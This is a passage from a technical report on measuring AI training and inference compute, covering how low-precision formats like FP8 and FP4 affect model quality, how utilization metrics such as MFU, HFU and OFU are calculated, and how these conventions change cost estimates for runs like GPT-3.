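| Micikevicius and colleagues | 175 billion parameters | not stated | FP8, simulated | BF16 | about 0.2% |
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 8 billion | 1 trillion | NVFP4 | BF16 | about 1.5% |
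| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 8 billion | 1 trillion | MXFP4 | BF16 | about 2.5% |
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion | 10 trillion | NVFP4 | FP8 | just over 1.5% |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 billion (55 billion active) | 20 trillion | NVFP4 | short BF16 branches | under 0.4% |

Training in FP8 barely reduces model quality. Micikevicius and colleagues trained GPT-style models of five sizes, from 126 million to 175 billion parameters, and reported perplexity, a version of the loss that roughly measures how many words the model is choosing between. Three-quarters of the way through training, the largest model's perplexity was 6.68 in FP8 and 6.65 in BF16. They attributed such differences to ordinary variation between runs, but FP8 was slightly worse at all five sizes, so there is probably a real penalty of around 0.2 percent. The experiment only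 simulated FP8, by rounding the inputs to FP8 values and then doing the arithmetic in a 16-bit format, so it is good evidence about the effect of rounding but not about speed.

Training in FP4 makes a model measurably worse than training in FP8. In the 12-billion-parameter test, the gap between the two stayed below 1 percent for most of the run and grew to just over 1.5 percent near the end. Scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, the FP4 model got 62.58 percent and the FP8 model 62.62. The FP4 model did worse on programming, averaging 56.7 against 59.5, but Nvidia suspects this difference is noise in the evaluation. That may be right, since the FP4 model also beat the FP8 model on some tests, including by 3 points on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

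The figure for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* probably understates the gap between FP4 and BF16. Nvidia took copies of the FP4 model after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, switched them to BF16 and trained each for another 74 billion tokens, rather than train a second 550-billion-parameter model in BF16, which would have been very expensive. Even the earliest copy had already trained on 5 trillion tokens in FP4, so it may never match a model trained in BF16 from the start. The 12-billion-parameter test is a stronger comparison because it included a full-length run in each format, and it found a larger gap.

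While training Nemotron 3 Super in FP4, Nvidia switched a copy of the model to an 8-bit format after 19 trillion tokens. The copy's loss improved, but none of its benchmark scores showed a lasting gain, so Nvidia finished the run in FP4. By the end, 7 percent of the weight gradients were exactly zero. In tests on a smaller model, FP4 produced about three times as many zeros as BF16 after the same amount of training, because it rounds very small gradients to zero. It is unclear whether this does any harm in longer runs.

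Kumar and colleagues looked for a general rule. They trained 465 small models at precisions from 3 to 16 bits and found that lowering the precision has the same effect on loss as removing parameters. A model with N parameters behaves like a full-precision model with fewer:

effective parameters = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))^3

P is the number of bits and γ is a constant that they fit to the data. The expression is cubed because the weights, the activations and the stored values that attention uses each lose some precision. They assumed that the compute an operation takes is proportional to its number of bits, so training compute is 6/16 × N × D × P, where D is the number of tokens. At 16 bits, this is the usual rule of 6 FLOPs per parameter per token.

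The best precision is the one that gives the most effective parameters for a given N × P, and the fit puts it at 7 to 8 bits. That implies a γ of about 3.9. A model's effective parameter count is then about 95 percent of its actual count at 16 bits, 66 percent at 8 bits and 26 percent at 4 bits. Dividing each share by its number of bits shows that, for the same N × P, 8-bit training gives about 38 percent more effective parameters than 16-bit training, while 4-bit training gives only about 9 percent more.

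The shape of this curve is more convincing than its numbers. Kumar and colleagues fitted it to models with at most 220 million parameters and 26 billion training tokens, and their largest check used a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They rounded to integers for the fit, and they point out that changes to a model's design can close much of the gap. *QuEST* (2025) fits a similar law to a different rounding method and finds that the best precision is around 4 bits. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) also uses an effective parameter count, but only for the weights. The value of a 4-bit operation therefore depends on the training method as well as the number of bits, and the methods are still improving.

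The precision of a finished model's weights does not indicate what its training cost. Developers often train in 16 bits and then round the weights to 8 or 4 bits to make inference cheaper, so a model released in a 4-bit format may have been trained entirely in BF16. Even rounding the weights during training saves no computation if the activations stay in 16 bits, because the chip needs both inputs to a multiplication in the same format.

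### How much an FP8 operation should count

The simplest convention is to count every operation as one, whatever its format, as OpenAI did in 2018. The 6-FLOP rule then works even when developers don't reveal which format they used, as many don't, and the count stays comparable with older scaling laws. The FP8 experiments also support this convention. If a run in FP8 ends up within about 0.2 percent of the same run in BF16, its operations were nearly as useful, and the lower price is a real saving.

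*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* objects that Huang's law mixes number formats, which it estimates makes Nvidia's progress look nearly twice as fast as it is. The paper adds that narrower formats can't keep providing gains. That is hard to dispute, because going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and two more would leave a single bit.

One way around this is to weight operations by their bits, as US export controls on AI chips do with a measure called total processing performance. It multiplies a chip's dense peak, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation, and uses the format that gives the highest result. The A100 scores 312 × 16 = 4,992, just over the 4,800 threshold that the October 2023 rules set for their strictest category. The H100 scores about 15,800 in both BF16 and FP8, so a manufacturer can't change the score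 by advertising a different tensor-core format. Bit-weighting also gives a middle estimate of progress. From the V100 to Rubin, total processing performance grew 70-fold, compared with 32-fold for 16-bit speed and 280-fold for speed in each chip's fastest format.

However, the number of bits is only a rough guide to what an operation costs. Rubin's bit-weighted score is 64,000 in BF16 and 140,000 in FP8, so the two formats no longer agree. Kumar and colleagues note that halving the precision usually gives less than twice the speed in practice. Formats with the same number of bits also differ, though a bit-weighted count treats them as equal. *FP8 versus INT8 for efficient deep learning inference* (2023) found that circuits for FP8 arithmetic are 50 to 180 percent less efficient than circuits for 8-bit integers (INT8), and that INT8 is also more accurate for most well-behaved networks. Micikevicius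 and colleagues instead found FP8 more accurate when they converted a trained GPT model with 6.7 billion parameters. Its perplexity was 8.51 in 16 bits, 8.41 in FP8 and 10.29 in INT8.

A third approach is to weight an operation by how much it improves the model. For example, *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* compares two 4-bit formats, MXFP4 and NVFP4, which have the same peak speed on Blackwell chips. The MXFP4 model needed 36 percent more tokens to reach the same loss, so by this standard an MXFP4 operation was worth 1/1.36, or about 74 percent, of an NVFP4 operation.

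The same experiment allows a rough guess at how NVFP4 compares with BF16. Training on 36 percent more tokens closed a gap of about 1 percent in loss. If each further percent required the same proportional increase, closing the remaining 1.5 percent gap to BF16 would take about 1.6 times as many tokens, and an NVFP4 operation would be worth about 63 percent of a BF16 one. This figure is probably too high, because each improvement in loss tends to take more data than the one before. But the 0.4 percent gap in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* would put it near 90 percent.

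Weighting by quality is the most meaningful of these methods for forecasting what AI systems will be able to do, but it is also the hardest to apply, because it needs a comparison run for each method and model size, and developers of the largest models rarely pay for one. A bit-weighted count would put a 4-bit operation at 25 percent of a 16-bit one, well below either estimate, and would make a model like Nemotron 3 Ultra look much smaller than it is. Counting all operations alike seems best for estimating the cost of a training run, as long as the analyst uses the peak speed of the format the run used.

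## How much of the peak a real workload achieves

An analyst who has the right peak for a run's number format also needs the utilization, which is the share of that peak the run achieved. Utilization is usually the least certain number in a cost estimate because developers rarely publish it, and those who do don't all calculate it the same way. Published figures for training large language models range from under 20 percent to over 50 percent, and a chip that generates text for a single user can run at less than 1 percent of its peak.

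### Calculating utilization from tokens per second

The standard measure is model FLOPs utilization (MFU), which Google researchers introduced in 2022:

MFU = tokens per second × FLOP per token ÷ peak FLOP/s

The FLOP count per token includes only the operations that the model mathematically requires, so anyone can calculate model FLOPs utilization (MFU) from the model's design, its training speed and the chip's datasheet, without access to the hardware.

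Hu (2026), in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta's Llama 3 family on Blackwell chips. In BF16, each chip processed 18,800 tokens per second. Without the lookup table for input tokens, the model has about 7.5 billion parameters, so the 6-FLOP rule gives 45 billion FLOP per token. Each chip therefore does 846 trillion useful operations per second, or 34 percent of its BF16 peak of 2,500 trillion.

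Hu counts 57.9 billion FLOP per token, which raises the MFU to 44 percent. The difference comes from attention. The usual formula, also given in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), adds 12 × layers × width × context length to the FLOP per token for attention. Hu's model has 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and a context of 8,192 tokens, so attention adds 12.9 billion. This formula assumes that the model compares every token with every other, but a language model compares each token only with earlier ones, which is half as many on average. The formula from Kaplan and colleagues counts half as much for attention, which lowers the MFU to 39 percent.

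So the same measured speed gives a utilization of 34, 39 or 44 percent, depending on which operations are counted. The count behind the 39 percent figure seems closest to what the model requires. For a cost estimate, though, it matters more that the MFU and the total for the training run are based on the same operations.

Hardware FLOPs utilization (HFU) divides by the same peak as MFU but counts every operation the chip executes. The two differ mainly when a developer uses recomputation to save memory. The backward pass needs the activations from the forward pass, which can take up more memory than the model itself. The developer can discard most of them and have the chip recalculate them during the backward pass. In the extreme case the chip repeats the whole forward pass, which adds 2 FLOP per parameter per token to the usual 6. A chip with an HFU of 40 percent then has an MFU of 30 percent.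 The repeated work adds to training time and cost but doesn't train the model any further.

### What monitoring tools call GPU utilization

Data center operators often mean something else by utilization. The "GPU utilization" in Nvidia's monitoring tool, nvidia-smi, is the share of time in which the chip was running at least one program, however few of its circuits the program used. Smolaks (2025), in *GPU utilization is a confusing metric*, points out that this figure can be 100 percent while the chip only moves data and does no computation. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) explains that the figure can also stay high while MFU drops if memory limits the job.

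Nvidia's data center design guides have claimed that its systems run at or near peak utilization on AI workloads. Smolaks calls this a half-truth at best, since even well-optimized models reach only 35 to 45 percent MFU. An analyst who puts a monitoring tool's 95 percent reading into the cost formula could estimate less than half the true cost of computation.

### Where the lost throughput goes

Matrix multiplication on a single chip runs about a fifth to a third below peak, largely because of power limits and matrix sizes that don't suit the hardware. Training a whole model adds further losses, including some from memory.

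The roofline model gives an upper limit on a chip's speed for a particular operation:

attainable FLOP/s = the smaller of peak FLOP/s and (memory bytes per second × FLOP per byte)

The two limits are equal at the ridge point, which is the peak divided by the memory bandwidth. An operation with fewer FLOP per byte than this leaves the arithmetic units idle until data arrives. The ridge point is 295 FLOP per byte for an H100 in BF16 and about 310 for a Blackwell chip, which can move about 8 trillion bytes per second. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* recommends this kind of analysis to check how well a chip suits a workload before running the full model.

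Large matrix multiplications are above the ridge point, but the steps between them are far below it. Adding two lists of 16-bit numbers takes one FLOP for every 6 bytes, because the chip reads two numbers and writes one. An H100 can do at most 0.56 trillion of these additions per second, which is less than 0.1 percent of its peak. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that matrix multiplications make up 99.8 percent of the FLOP in a transformer layer. If the other 0.2 percent run at a hundredth of the speed, they take about 17 percent of the time.

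Developers can reduce this loss by fusing steps, so that the chip does several things to each number before writing it back to memory. In Hu's tests of training in 4-bit arithmetic, each chip processed 27,600 tokens per second with Nvidia's standard software. Hu's fastest version, which fuses the conversion to 4 bits with neighboring steps, processed 37,900 on the same type of chip, or 37 percent more.

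Memory bandwidth has become a tighter limit over time. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, computing speed doubled about every 2.3 years, while memory bandwidth doubled only every 4.1 years. At those rates the ridge point doubles about every five years, although it hardly changed between the H100 and Blackwell.

Communication between chips also takes time. In the simplest arrangement, each chip holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch (the tokens used for one update of the weights). The chips then have to average their gradients. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 16-bit gradients, each chip sends about 32 billion bytes per update with the usual method, which takes 0.64 seconds over a network link that carries 50 billion bytes per second.

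Suppose the batch is 4.2 million tokens and each chip does 400 trillion useful operations per second when it isn't waiting. On 64 chips the arithmetic takes 7.9 seconds, so the 0.64-second exchange adds 8 percent. On 512 chips the arithmetic takes one second, but the exchange still takes 0.64 seconds. This is why MFU usually falls when a developer spreads the same batch over more chips.

Software can hide much of the delay by sending the gradients for the last layers while the chip is still working on the earlier ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts the overhead at roughly 10 to 15 percent on 64 chips for a method that also divides the parameters among them. It adds that on a 512-chip cluster, assigning servers to a job at random can make the job two or three times slower because of network congestion.

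If a model is too large for one chip, the developer may also divide its layers into stages that work like an assembly line. At the start of each batch the later stages have nothing to do until the first pieces reach them. The backward pass runs from the last stage to the first, so at the end of the batch the later stages finish early and wait for the earlier ones. With p stages, and a batch that the developer cuts into m pieces, each chip is idle for this share of the time:

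idle share = (p − 1) ÷ (m + p − 1)

With four stages and the batch cut into 12 pieces, the idle time is 3/15, or 20 percent, in the middle of the guide's range of 15 to 25 percent for four stages. Cutting the batch into 48 pieces would reduce the idle time to 6 percent, but each piece has to contain at least one sequence of text, so the batch size limits the number of pieces.

These losses multiply. Suppose matrix multiplications run at 75 percent of peak, memory-bound steps take 17 percent of the time, communication takes 12 percent and pipeline gaps take 20 percent. The MFU is then 0.75 × 0.83 × 0.88 × 0.80, or 44 percent, although no single loss exceeds 25 percent. If the chips also repeat every forward pass to save memory, the MFU falls to 33 percent, while the HFU stays at 44 percent.

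### Failures and restarts

MFU includes all of those losses because each one lowers the number of tokens per second. It usually leaves out failures, because developers tend to measure tokens per second while training is running smoothly. To include them, an analyst needs an average over the whole run:

whole-run utilization = total model FLOP ÷ (chips × total seconds × peak FLOP/s)

When a chip fails, the whole job typically stops and restarts from the last saved copy of the model. Smolaks reports that a run Meta described in 2024 had 419 component failures in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours. If lost work and restarting took 15 minutes per failure, the run lost 8 percent of its time. At the same rate of one failure per 51,000 chip-hours, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have a failure every half hour, and losing 15 minutes each time would waste half the run. Very large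 clusters therefore need much faster recovery to keep the same utilization.

Reflection AI released the model Beam in 2026. The Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives its MFU as 21 percent in steady operation and 18 percent counting the warm-up after restarts. The useful operations therefore cost 17 percent more than the steady figure implies, so a cost estimate should use the 18 percent figure.

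A company that owns its chips also pays for them when they are idle. Smolaks cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimate that GPU servers do useful work 75 to 85 percent of the time. If a chip is busy 80 percent of the time and averages 40 percent utilization while busy, its owner gets 32 percent of the peak. Utilization averaged over a whole run leaves out the idle time between runs. This matters less for someone who rents chips by the hour, since the rental price already includes the cost of idle time.

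### Measured values

Sources disagree even about the hardware utilization of GPT-3's training run, which OpenAI did on V100s. Epoch AI cites 25 percent, from a 2021 paper by Patterson and colleagues on the carbon emissions of AI training. But that paper also gives a measured speed of 24.6 trillion FLOP/s per chip, which is 20 percent of the V100's 16-bit peak. Google's 2022 PaLM paper puts GPT-3's MFU at 21.3 percent.

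In 2021 a team from Nvidia, Stanford and Microsoft reported much higher values, 43 to 52 percent, using Megatron-LM software on Nvidia A100s. Their count included a repeated forward pass, so these are HFU figures. Multiplying by 6/8 gives an MFU of 32 to 39 percent. Google reported both measures for PaLM, with an MFU of 46.2 percent and an HFU of 57.8 percent. PaLM was higher on both measures, but comparing Megatron's HFU of 52 percent with PaLM's MFU of 46.2 percent would make Megatron look more efficient.

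*Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites an MFU of 38 to 43 percent for Meta's Llama 3.1. DeepSeek's technical report provides enough data to calculate the throughput for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek trained the model, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens in 2.664 million H800 GPU-hours. The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same BF16 and FP8 peaks. By the 6-FLOP rule, the training took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which averages 343 trillion FLOP per second on each chip.

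| Run | Chip | Peak in the denominator | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters (2020) | V100 | FP16 | 20–25% |
| Megatron-LM, up to 1 trillion (2021) | A100 | 16-bit | 32–39% MFU, 43–52% HFU |
| PaLM, 540 billion (2022) | TPU v4 | BF16 | 46% MFU, 58% HFU |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion (2024) | H100 | BF16 | 38–43% |
| DeepSeek-V3, 37 billion active (2024) | H800 | BF16 / FP8 | 35% / 17% |
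| 608 jobs at Nvidia (2025), Pedersen and colleagues | H100 | BF16 | 25% on average |
| 8-billion speed test (2026), Hu | Blackwell | BF16 | 44% |
| Beam, 23 billion active (2026) | B300 | BF16 | 21% steady, 18% with restarts |

The values up to 2024 are mainly of historical interest. Utilization seems to have improved steadily from GPT-3 to PaLM, but the improvement did not continue in more recent runs. Beam's utilization is about half that of Llama 3.1, although Beam used a much newer chip.

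One likely reason is the move to mixtures of experts. Beam uses only 23.4 billion of its 501 billion parameters on each token, so each expert gets a small share of the batch, and the chip multiplies smaller matrices for each set of weights it reads. Tokens must also move between the chips that hold different experts. The design can still be a good choice despite a low MFU, because a dense model of the same size would need about 21 times as many operations per token.

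Utilization also varies a great deal within one run, so a developer could truthfully report very different figures for the same model. *EngGPT2* (2026), the report on an open model, gives an average MFU of about 21 percent for a training phase on up to 512 GPUs, with peaks of 31 percent. A later phase on 64 GPUs averaged only 8 percent, partly because of how it processed and masked the data.

Published MFU values probably overstate typical utilization, since teams with high figures have more reason to publish them. When Nvidia reviewed its own large clusters, training MFU averaged about 20 percent over two weeks, though only about a fifth of the workloads had a reported MFU. Pedersen and colleagues, by contrast, give 35 to 50 percent as the healthy range. For a dense model from an experienced team, the 30 to 40 percent that estimators usually assume still seems reasonable. For a very sparse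 model like Beam, 20 percent is a better guess, at least when the analyst divides by the BF16 peak.

### Faster runs with lower utilization

DeepSeek trained V3 mostly in FP8, so the table gives its utilization against two peaks. The run's 343 trillion operations per second are 35 percent of the BF16 peak and 17 percent of the FP8 peak. An engineer can use the FP8 figure to see how much of the chip's fastest hardware the run left unused, while the BF16 figure makes it easier to compare the run's speed with older runs in BF16.

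Switching to a narrower format can speed up a run while lowering its MFU. Suppose an H100 achieves 40 percent of its BF16 peak, or 396 trillion FLOP/s. If switching to FP8 makes the run 40 percent faster, the chip does 554 trillion FLOP/s and each operation costs 29 percent less, but MFU falls to 28 percent because it is now measured against the higher FP8 peak.

Hu's 4-bit training is a more extreme case. One version processed 37,200 tokens per second per chip, about twice as many as in BF16, though its training loss ended 2 percent higher. Hu reports its utilization as 86.3 percent, based on the BF16 peak. Its utilization is 22 percent when based on Blackwell's FP4 peak of about 10,000 trillion FLOP per second, half the figure for the slower BF16 run. If the 4-bit run had been another 16 percent faster, its utilization based on the BF16 peak would have exceeded 100 percent.

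Part of the decline happens even in pure matrix multiplication. Pedersen and colleagues measured the multiplication of large square matrices on a GB200, where FP4 should be four times as fast as BF16. FP4 was about 3.4 times as fast, partly because the chip must also process the scale factors for each small block of numbers.

For runs that mix formats, they calculate an effective peak:

effective peak = total FLOP ÷ (sum of each format's FLOP ÷ that format's peak)

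For the mix of FP4 and BF16 in Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter test, the effective peak on Blackwell is about 6,760 trillion FLOP/s, or 2.7 times the BF16 peak. Nvidia also used an effective peak to track MFU during a training run on 6,144 GB200s that mixed BF16, FP8 and FP4. While debugging, the developers sometimes switched the whole run to BF16. The speed stayed about the same, but the reported MFU rose because it was measured against a lower peak. The unchanged speed suggests that arithmetic wasn't the bottleneck in that run, so the narrower formats were saving little or no time.

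Other groups calculate MFU differently. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, always divides by the BF16 peak. For Google's TPUs, it also counts only the time the chip spends on the model's arithmetic, so waiting for other chips doesn't lower the result. Its TPU figures are therefore not comparable with an MFU based on total time.

The choice of peak doesn't change the estimated cost of a run if the utilization was calculated against the same peak. For DeepSeek-V3, multiplying 35 percent by 989 trillion gives nearly the same speed as multiplying 17 percent by the FP8 peak of 1,979 trillion. But multiplying 35 percent by the FP8 peak makes the run look half as expensive as it was. Multiplying Hu's 86 percent by the FP4 peak would produce a fourfold error.

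### Checking MFU against the hardware

MFU also depends on software that counts the model's operations correctly, which is difficult when designs keep changing. Pedersen and colleagues, who work at Nvidia, checked it in May 2026 with a measure that needs no information about the model. Their overall FLOP utilization (OFU) uses two readings from the chip:

OFU = share of cycles in which the tensor cores are working × clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed

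If an H100's tensor cores are busy in 40 percent of cycles and the chip runs at 1,500 MHz instead of its tensor-core maximum of 1,830 MHz, the OFU is 33 percent. The number format doesn't affect the result, because the formula counts busy cycles rather than operations.

The team compared OFU with reported MFU for 608 training jobs that an Nvidia research group ran in August and September 2025, each on between 8 and 5,888 H100s. Mean utilization was about 25 percent by either measure, but the correlation between the two across individual jobs was only 0.53. It rose to 0.78 after the team excluded 82 jobs whose operations the training software had miscounted.

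In one group of jobs, the model compressed its activations from a width of 2,048 to 512 before sending them to its experts, but the software counted the experts' FLOPs at the full width. For one such job on 288 chips, the software reported an MFU of 54 percent, among the highest on the cluster. The chips' own readings showed 26 percent, and the corrected MFU was 18 percent. In the other group, the models had several kinds of layers, and the software counted all of them as ordinary attention and dense layers. It reported 25 percent for a typical job, while the chips' readings showed 16 percent.

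These mistakes occurred in Nvidia's own software, on its own cluster. An outside analyst who has only a published MFU for a new kind of model cannot detect such an error, which can change the cost estimate by a factor of three.

OFU also has weaknesses. Even without the miscounted jobs, OFU differed from the reported MFU by more than 10 percentage points in 17 percent of the jobs. OFU also counts work that contributes nothing to the model. For example, chips pad matrices with zeros when the dimensions don't divide evenly, which adds 2 to 3 percent to the operations for large, well-aligned matrices and more for others.

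Recomputation has a larger effect. The reported MFU for an 8-billion-parameter video generation model was 26 percent, while its OFU was 34 percent. Pedersen and colleagues traced the gap to a repeated forward pass that the software hadn't counted. Counting it raised the figure to 33 percent, which they treat as the corrected MFU. But by the usual definitions, 26 percent is the MFU and 33 percent is the HFU. OFU is therefore closer to a measure of HFU, and using it in a cost estimate would understate the cost of useful computation.

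OFU is useful for finding waste. On one job with 256 H100s, an unexpectedly low OFU led the developers to a debugging option that somebody had left on. Turning it off raised utilization 2.5-fold, so each useful operation had been costing 2.5 times as much as necessary.

### Why generating text uses so little of the peak

In training, the whole text already exists, so the chip can process thousands of tokens each time it reads the model's weights from memory. When a model generates text, it has to finish each token before it can start the next, so a chip generating a single text has to read every weight for each token.

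In BF16, each weight takes 2 bytes and needs 2 FLOP per token, so a chip writing one text does 1 FLOP for each byte it reads. An H100 needs 295 to reach its peak, which limits its utilization to 1/295, or about 0.3 percent. If it writes several texts at the same time, it can use each weight for all of them before reading the next:

FLOP per byte = 2 × batch size ÷ 2 = batch size

By this calculation, the chip could only reach its peak with a batch of at least 295 texts. Real systems do worse, because the model also has to read its stored attention values, called the KV cache, for every text. Unlike the weights, this cache is different for each text, so a larger batch doesn't reduce the time per text spent reading it.

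An 8-billion-parameter model with Llama 3's design stores about 131,000 bytes in the cache for each token of context. A text of 8,192 tokens therefore takes up 1.07 billion bytes, in addition to 16 billion bytes of weights. Generating the next token takes about 20 billion FLOP, including attention. The table shows the best an H100 could do if reading from memory were the only limit.

| Texts at once | Gigabytes read per step | Time per step | Tokens per second for each text | Share of BF16 peak |
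|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 5.1 ms | 196 | 0.4% |
| 32 | 50 | 15 ms | 66 | 4.4% |
| 59 | 79 | 24 ms | 42 | 5.1% |

The chip's 80 gigabytes of memory are full at 59 texts. Even with unlimited memory capacity, utilization could not exceed about 6 percent, because each additional text adds only about 19 FLOP per byte of its cache. Shorter contexts, smaller caches and narrower number formats help. Reading a user's prompt is also much more efficient than writing the answer, because the chip can process the prompt's tokens together. But the 40 percent utilization an analyst might assume for training is far too high for generating long texts on this chip.

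Larger batches also make each user wait longer, so a company that promises quick answers can't get the full gain in utilization. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports MLPerf results for Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a system built from Rubin chips. With five requests at once, the system produced 804 tokens per second in total, or 161 for each request. With 1,536 requests, it produced 48,929 in total but only 32 for each, and the slowest tenth of requests waited at least 9.2 seconds for their first token, up from at least 0.2. If both tests used the same model and number of chips, the larger batch raised utilization about 61-fold.

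Reinforcement learning also tends to achieve a low share of peak, because the model has to generate its own training data. It writes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the developer trains the model on the results. Each token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter to generate and another 6 to train on. If generation runs at 5 percent of peak and training at 40 percent, generation accounts for a quarter of the operations but 73 percent of the chip time. Average utilization is then 8 ÷ (2/0.05 + 6/0.40), or about 15 percent. It can fall further if chips wait for the longest attempts to finish or for code the model wrote to run.

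Reflection AI used 10,500 GB300 chips for four weeks of reinforcement learning on Beam, or about 7 million chip-hours if all the chips ran the whole time. Pretraining took roughly 2 million, judging by the model's size, its 23.8 trillion training tokens and the 18 percent utilization. At the same utilization, reinforcement learning would have used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, over three times as many as pretraining. At 5 percent, it would have used 3 × 10^24, slightly fewer than pretraining. We can estimate the cost of reinforcement learning from its chip-hours, but the number of operations is very uncertain.

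### Measuring inference without FLOP

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index as an alternative to comparing chips by FLOP/s. The index also accounts for memory and communication between chips. It rates each chip by how much work it could do on a fixed set of tasks, relative to an Nvidia GB300.

Nexithon Technologies reports that the index rates a GB300 at about 25 times the capacity of an H100 on agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps using tools. The GB300's 8-bit peak is only 2.5 times as high, so it gets about ten times as much output from each FLOP/s of 8-bit peak on these tasks. An analyst who assumed the same utilization for both chips would underestimate the GB300's relative capacity by a factor of about ten. Part of the difference may come from 4-bit arithmetic, which the H100 lacks.

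Connections between chips also strongly affect achieved performance. The index rates a GB300 in a system that links 72 chips at 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in a server that links eight, although both use the same generation of silicon. A price series based on peak FLOP/s would treat them as nearly identical.

The index estimates capacity with a model of the hardware, so its results depend on the workload chosen and the software efficiency assumed. Software can make a large difference. In a test by WEKA and Nebius, which Nexithon Technologies also describes, a server with eight B300 chips ran hundreds of coding sessions for eight hours. When the server kept earlier context only in the chips' own memory, 60 percent of its prompt processing repeated earlier work. Adding shared storage for that context raised output per chip-hour 3.7-fold on the same chips.

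*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) combines the index with sales data to estimate the capacity of the world's stock of AI chips. Capacity for agentic tasks grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total 8-bit FLOP/s grew 2.6-fold. A forecast based only on FLOP/s would have underestimated the growth in inference capacity by a factor of about 1.8.

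## One training run priced under different conventions

GPT-3's training run is a good test of how much these choices matter because its operation count and actual speed are both public. Every row below is for the same 3.14 × 10^23 operations on V100s rented at a hypothetical $1 an hour, and only the assumed speed changes. The GPU-years column shows how long one chip would take to do the whole run.

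| Convention | Trillion FLOP/s per chip | FLOP per dollar | GPU-years | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 peak | 15.7 | 5.7 × 10^16 | 634 | $5.6 million |
| One-third of FP32 peak | 5.2 | 1.9 × 10^16 | 1,903 | $16.7 million |
| Tensor-core peak | 125 | 4.5 × 10^17 | 80 | $0.7 million |
| One-third of tensor-core peak | 41.7 | 1.5 × 10^17 | 239 | $2.1 million |
| Measured speed | 24.6 | 8.9 × 10^16 | 405 | $3.5 million |

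Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) got the measured speed from OpenAI and reported it in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*. OpenAI assumed the one-third utilization in its 2018 analysis.

The highest cost is 24 times the lowest. The choice of number format accounts for a factor of 8, since the tensor-core peak is 8 times the FP32 peak. The remaining factor of 3 depends on whether the analyst allows for utilization.

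Neither FP32 row can describe the real run, because the measured speed is 57 percent above the chip's FP32 peak. Yet the FP32 peak gives a slightly more accurate cost estimate than the more sensible one-third of the tensor-core peak. The first estimate is 1.6 times too high and the second is 1.7 times too low, because GPT-3 achieved only 20 percent utilization. Using the wrong format makes the chip look 8 times slower, while ignoring utilization makes it look 5 times faster, and these errors happen to partly cancel. They cancel less on newer chips. An H100 running at 40 percent of its BF16 peak is about six times as fast as its FP32 peak, so the same shortcut would overestimate the cost sixfold.

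Published estimates for GPT-3 have assumed very different chip speeds. *Carbontracker* (2020), which introduced a tool for tracking training energy, assumed that the fastest version of the V100 ran constantly at its tensor-core peak of 130 trillion FLOP/s. That gives 27,956 GPU-days, or 77 GPU-years. At the chip's maximum power of 250 watts, and with the paper's 12.5 percent added for data center overhead, the run would have used about 189 megawatt-hours. Patterson and colleagues put the actual figure at 1,287 megawatt-hours, nearly seven times as much.

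### The $4.6 million estimate

The most widely quoted estimate of GPT-3's training cost is $4.6 million. It comes from *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, a 2020 blog post by Chuan Li for Lambda, a company that rents out GPUs. Li divided 3.14 × 10^23 operations by 28 trillion FLOP/s and got 1.12 × 10^10 seconds, or 355 years on one V100. At $1.50 an hour, the total is 355 × 365 × 24 × $1.50, or $4.66 million.

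Li gives the V100's theoretical speed as 28 trillion FLOPs per second. Li explains in a footnote that this is twice the chip's FP32 peak of 14 trillion, which makes it the FP16 peak of the ordinary units. (These figures are for the PCIe card. The table above gives Nvidia's FP32 peak for the SXM2 module, 15.7 trillion.) Li also gives the tensor-core peak, 112 trillion, but didn't expect training to get close to it. According to Li, mixed precision in practice made image models less than twice as fast as FP32, and language models up to four times as fast.

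The "theoretical" speed was only 14 percent above the speed OpenAI measured. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) notes how close the two are, and treats Li's figure as 25 percent utilization of the tensor-core peak. Leaving out the tensor cores made the chip look four times slower, but leaving out utilization roughly offset this. Li's footnote suggests that the close match was partly good judgment, though nobody outside OpenAI could have known the real speed in June 2020.

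Li's estimate of $4.6 million works much better as a best guess than as a minimum, which is how Li presented it with the words "even at theoretical 28 TFLOPS". At the measured speed and the same rent, the run would have cost $5.3 million. A PCIe card running at its tensor-core peak would need only 89 GPU-years, which would cost $1.2 million.

*Astronomia ex machina* (2022), a review of neural networks in astronomy, also gives 28 trillion FLOP/s as the V100's half-precision throughput. It estimates that training GPT-3 used 933 megawatt-hours on 10,000 chips. The real figure was 38 percent higher because of three differences that compound. Speed accounts for 14 percent, power draw for 10 percent (the chips and their servers drew 330 watts per chip rather than 300), and cooling and other data center overhead for another 10 percent. Using the real peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s without a utilization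 factor would have made the estimate much less accurate.

### What an hour on a V100 costs

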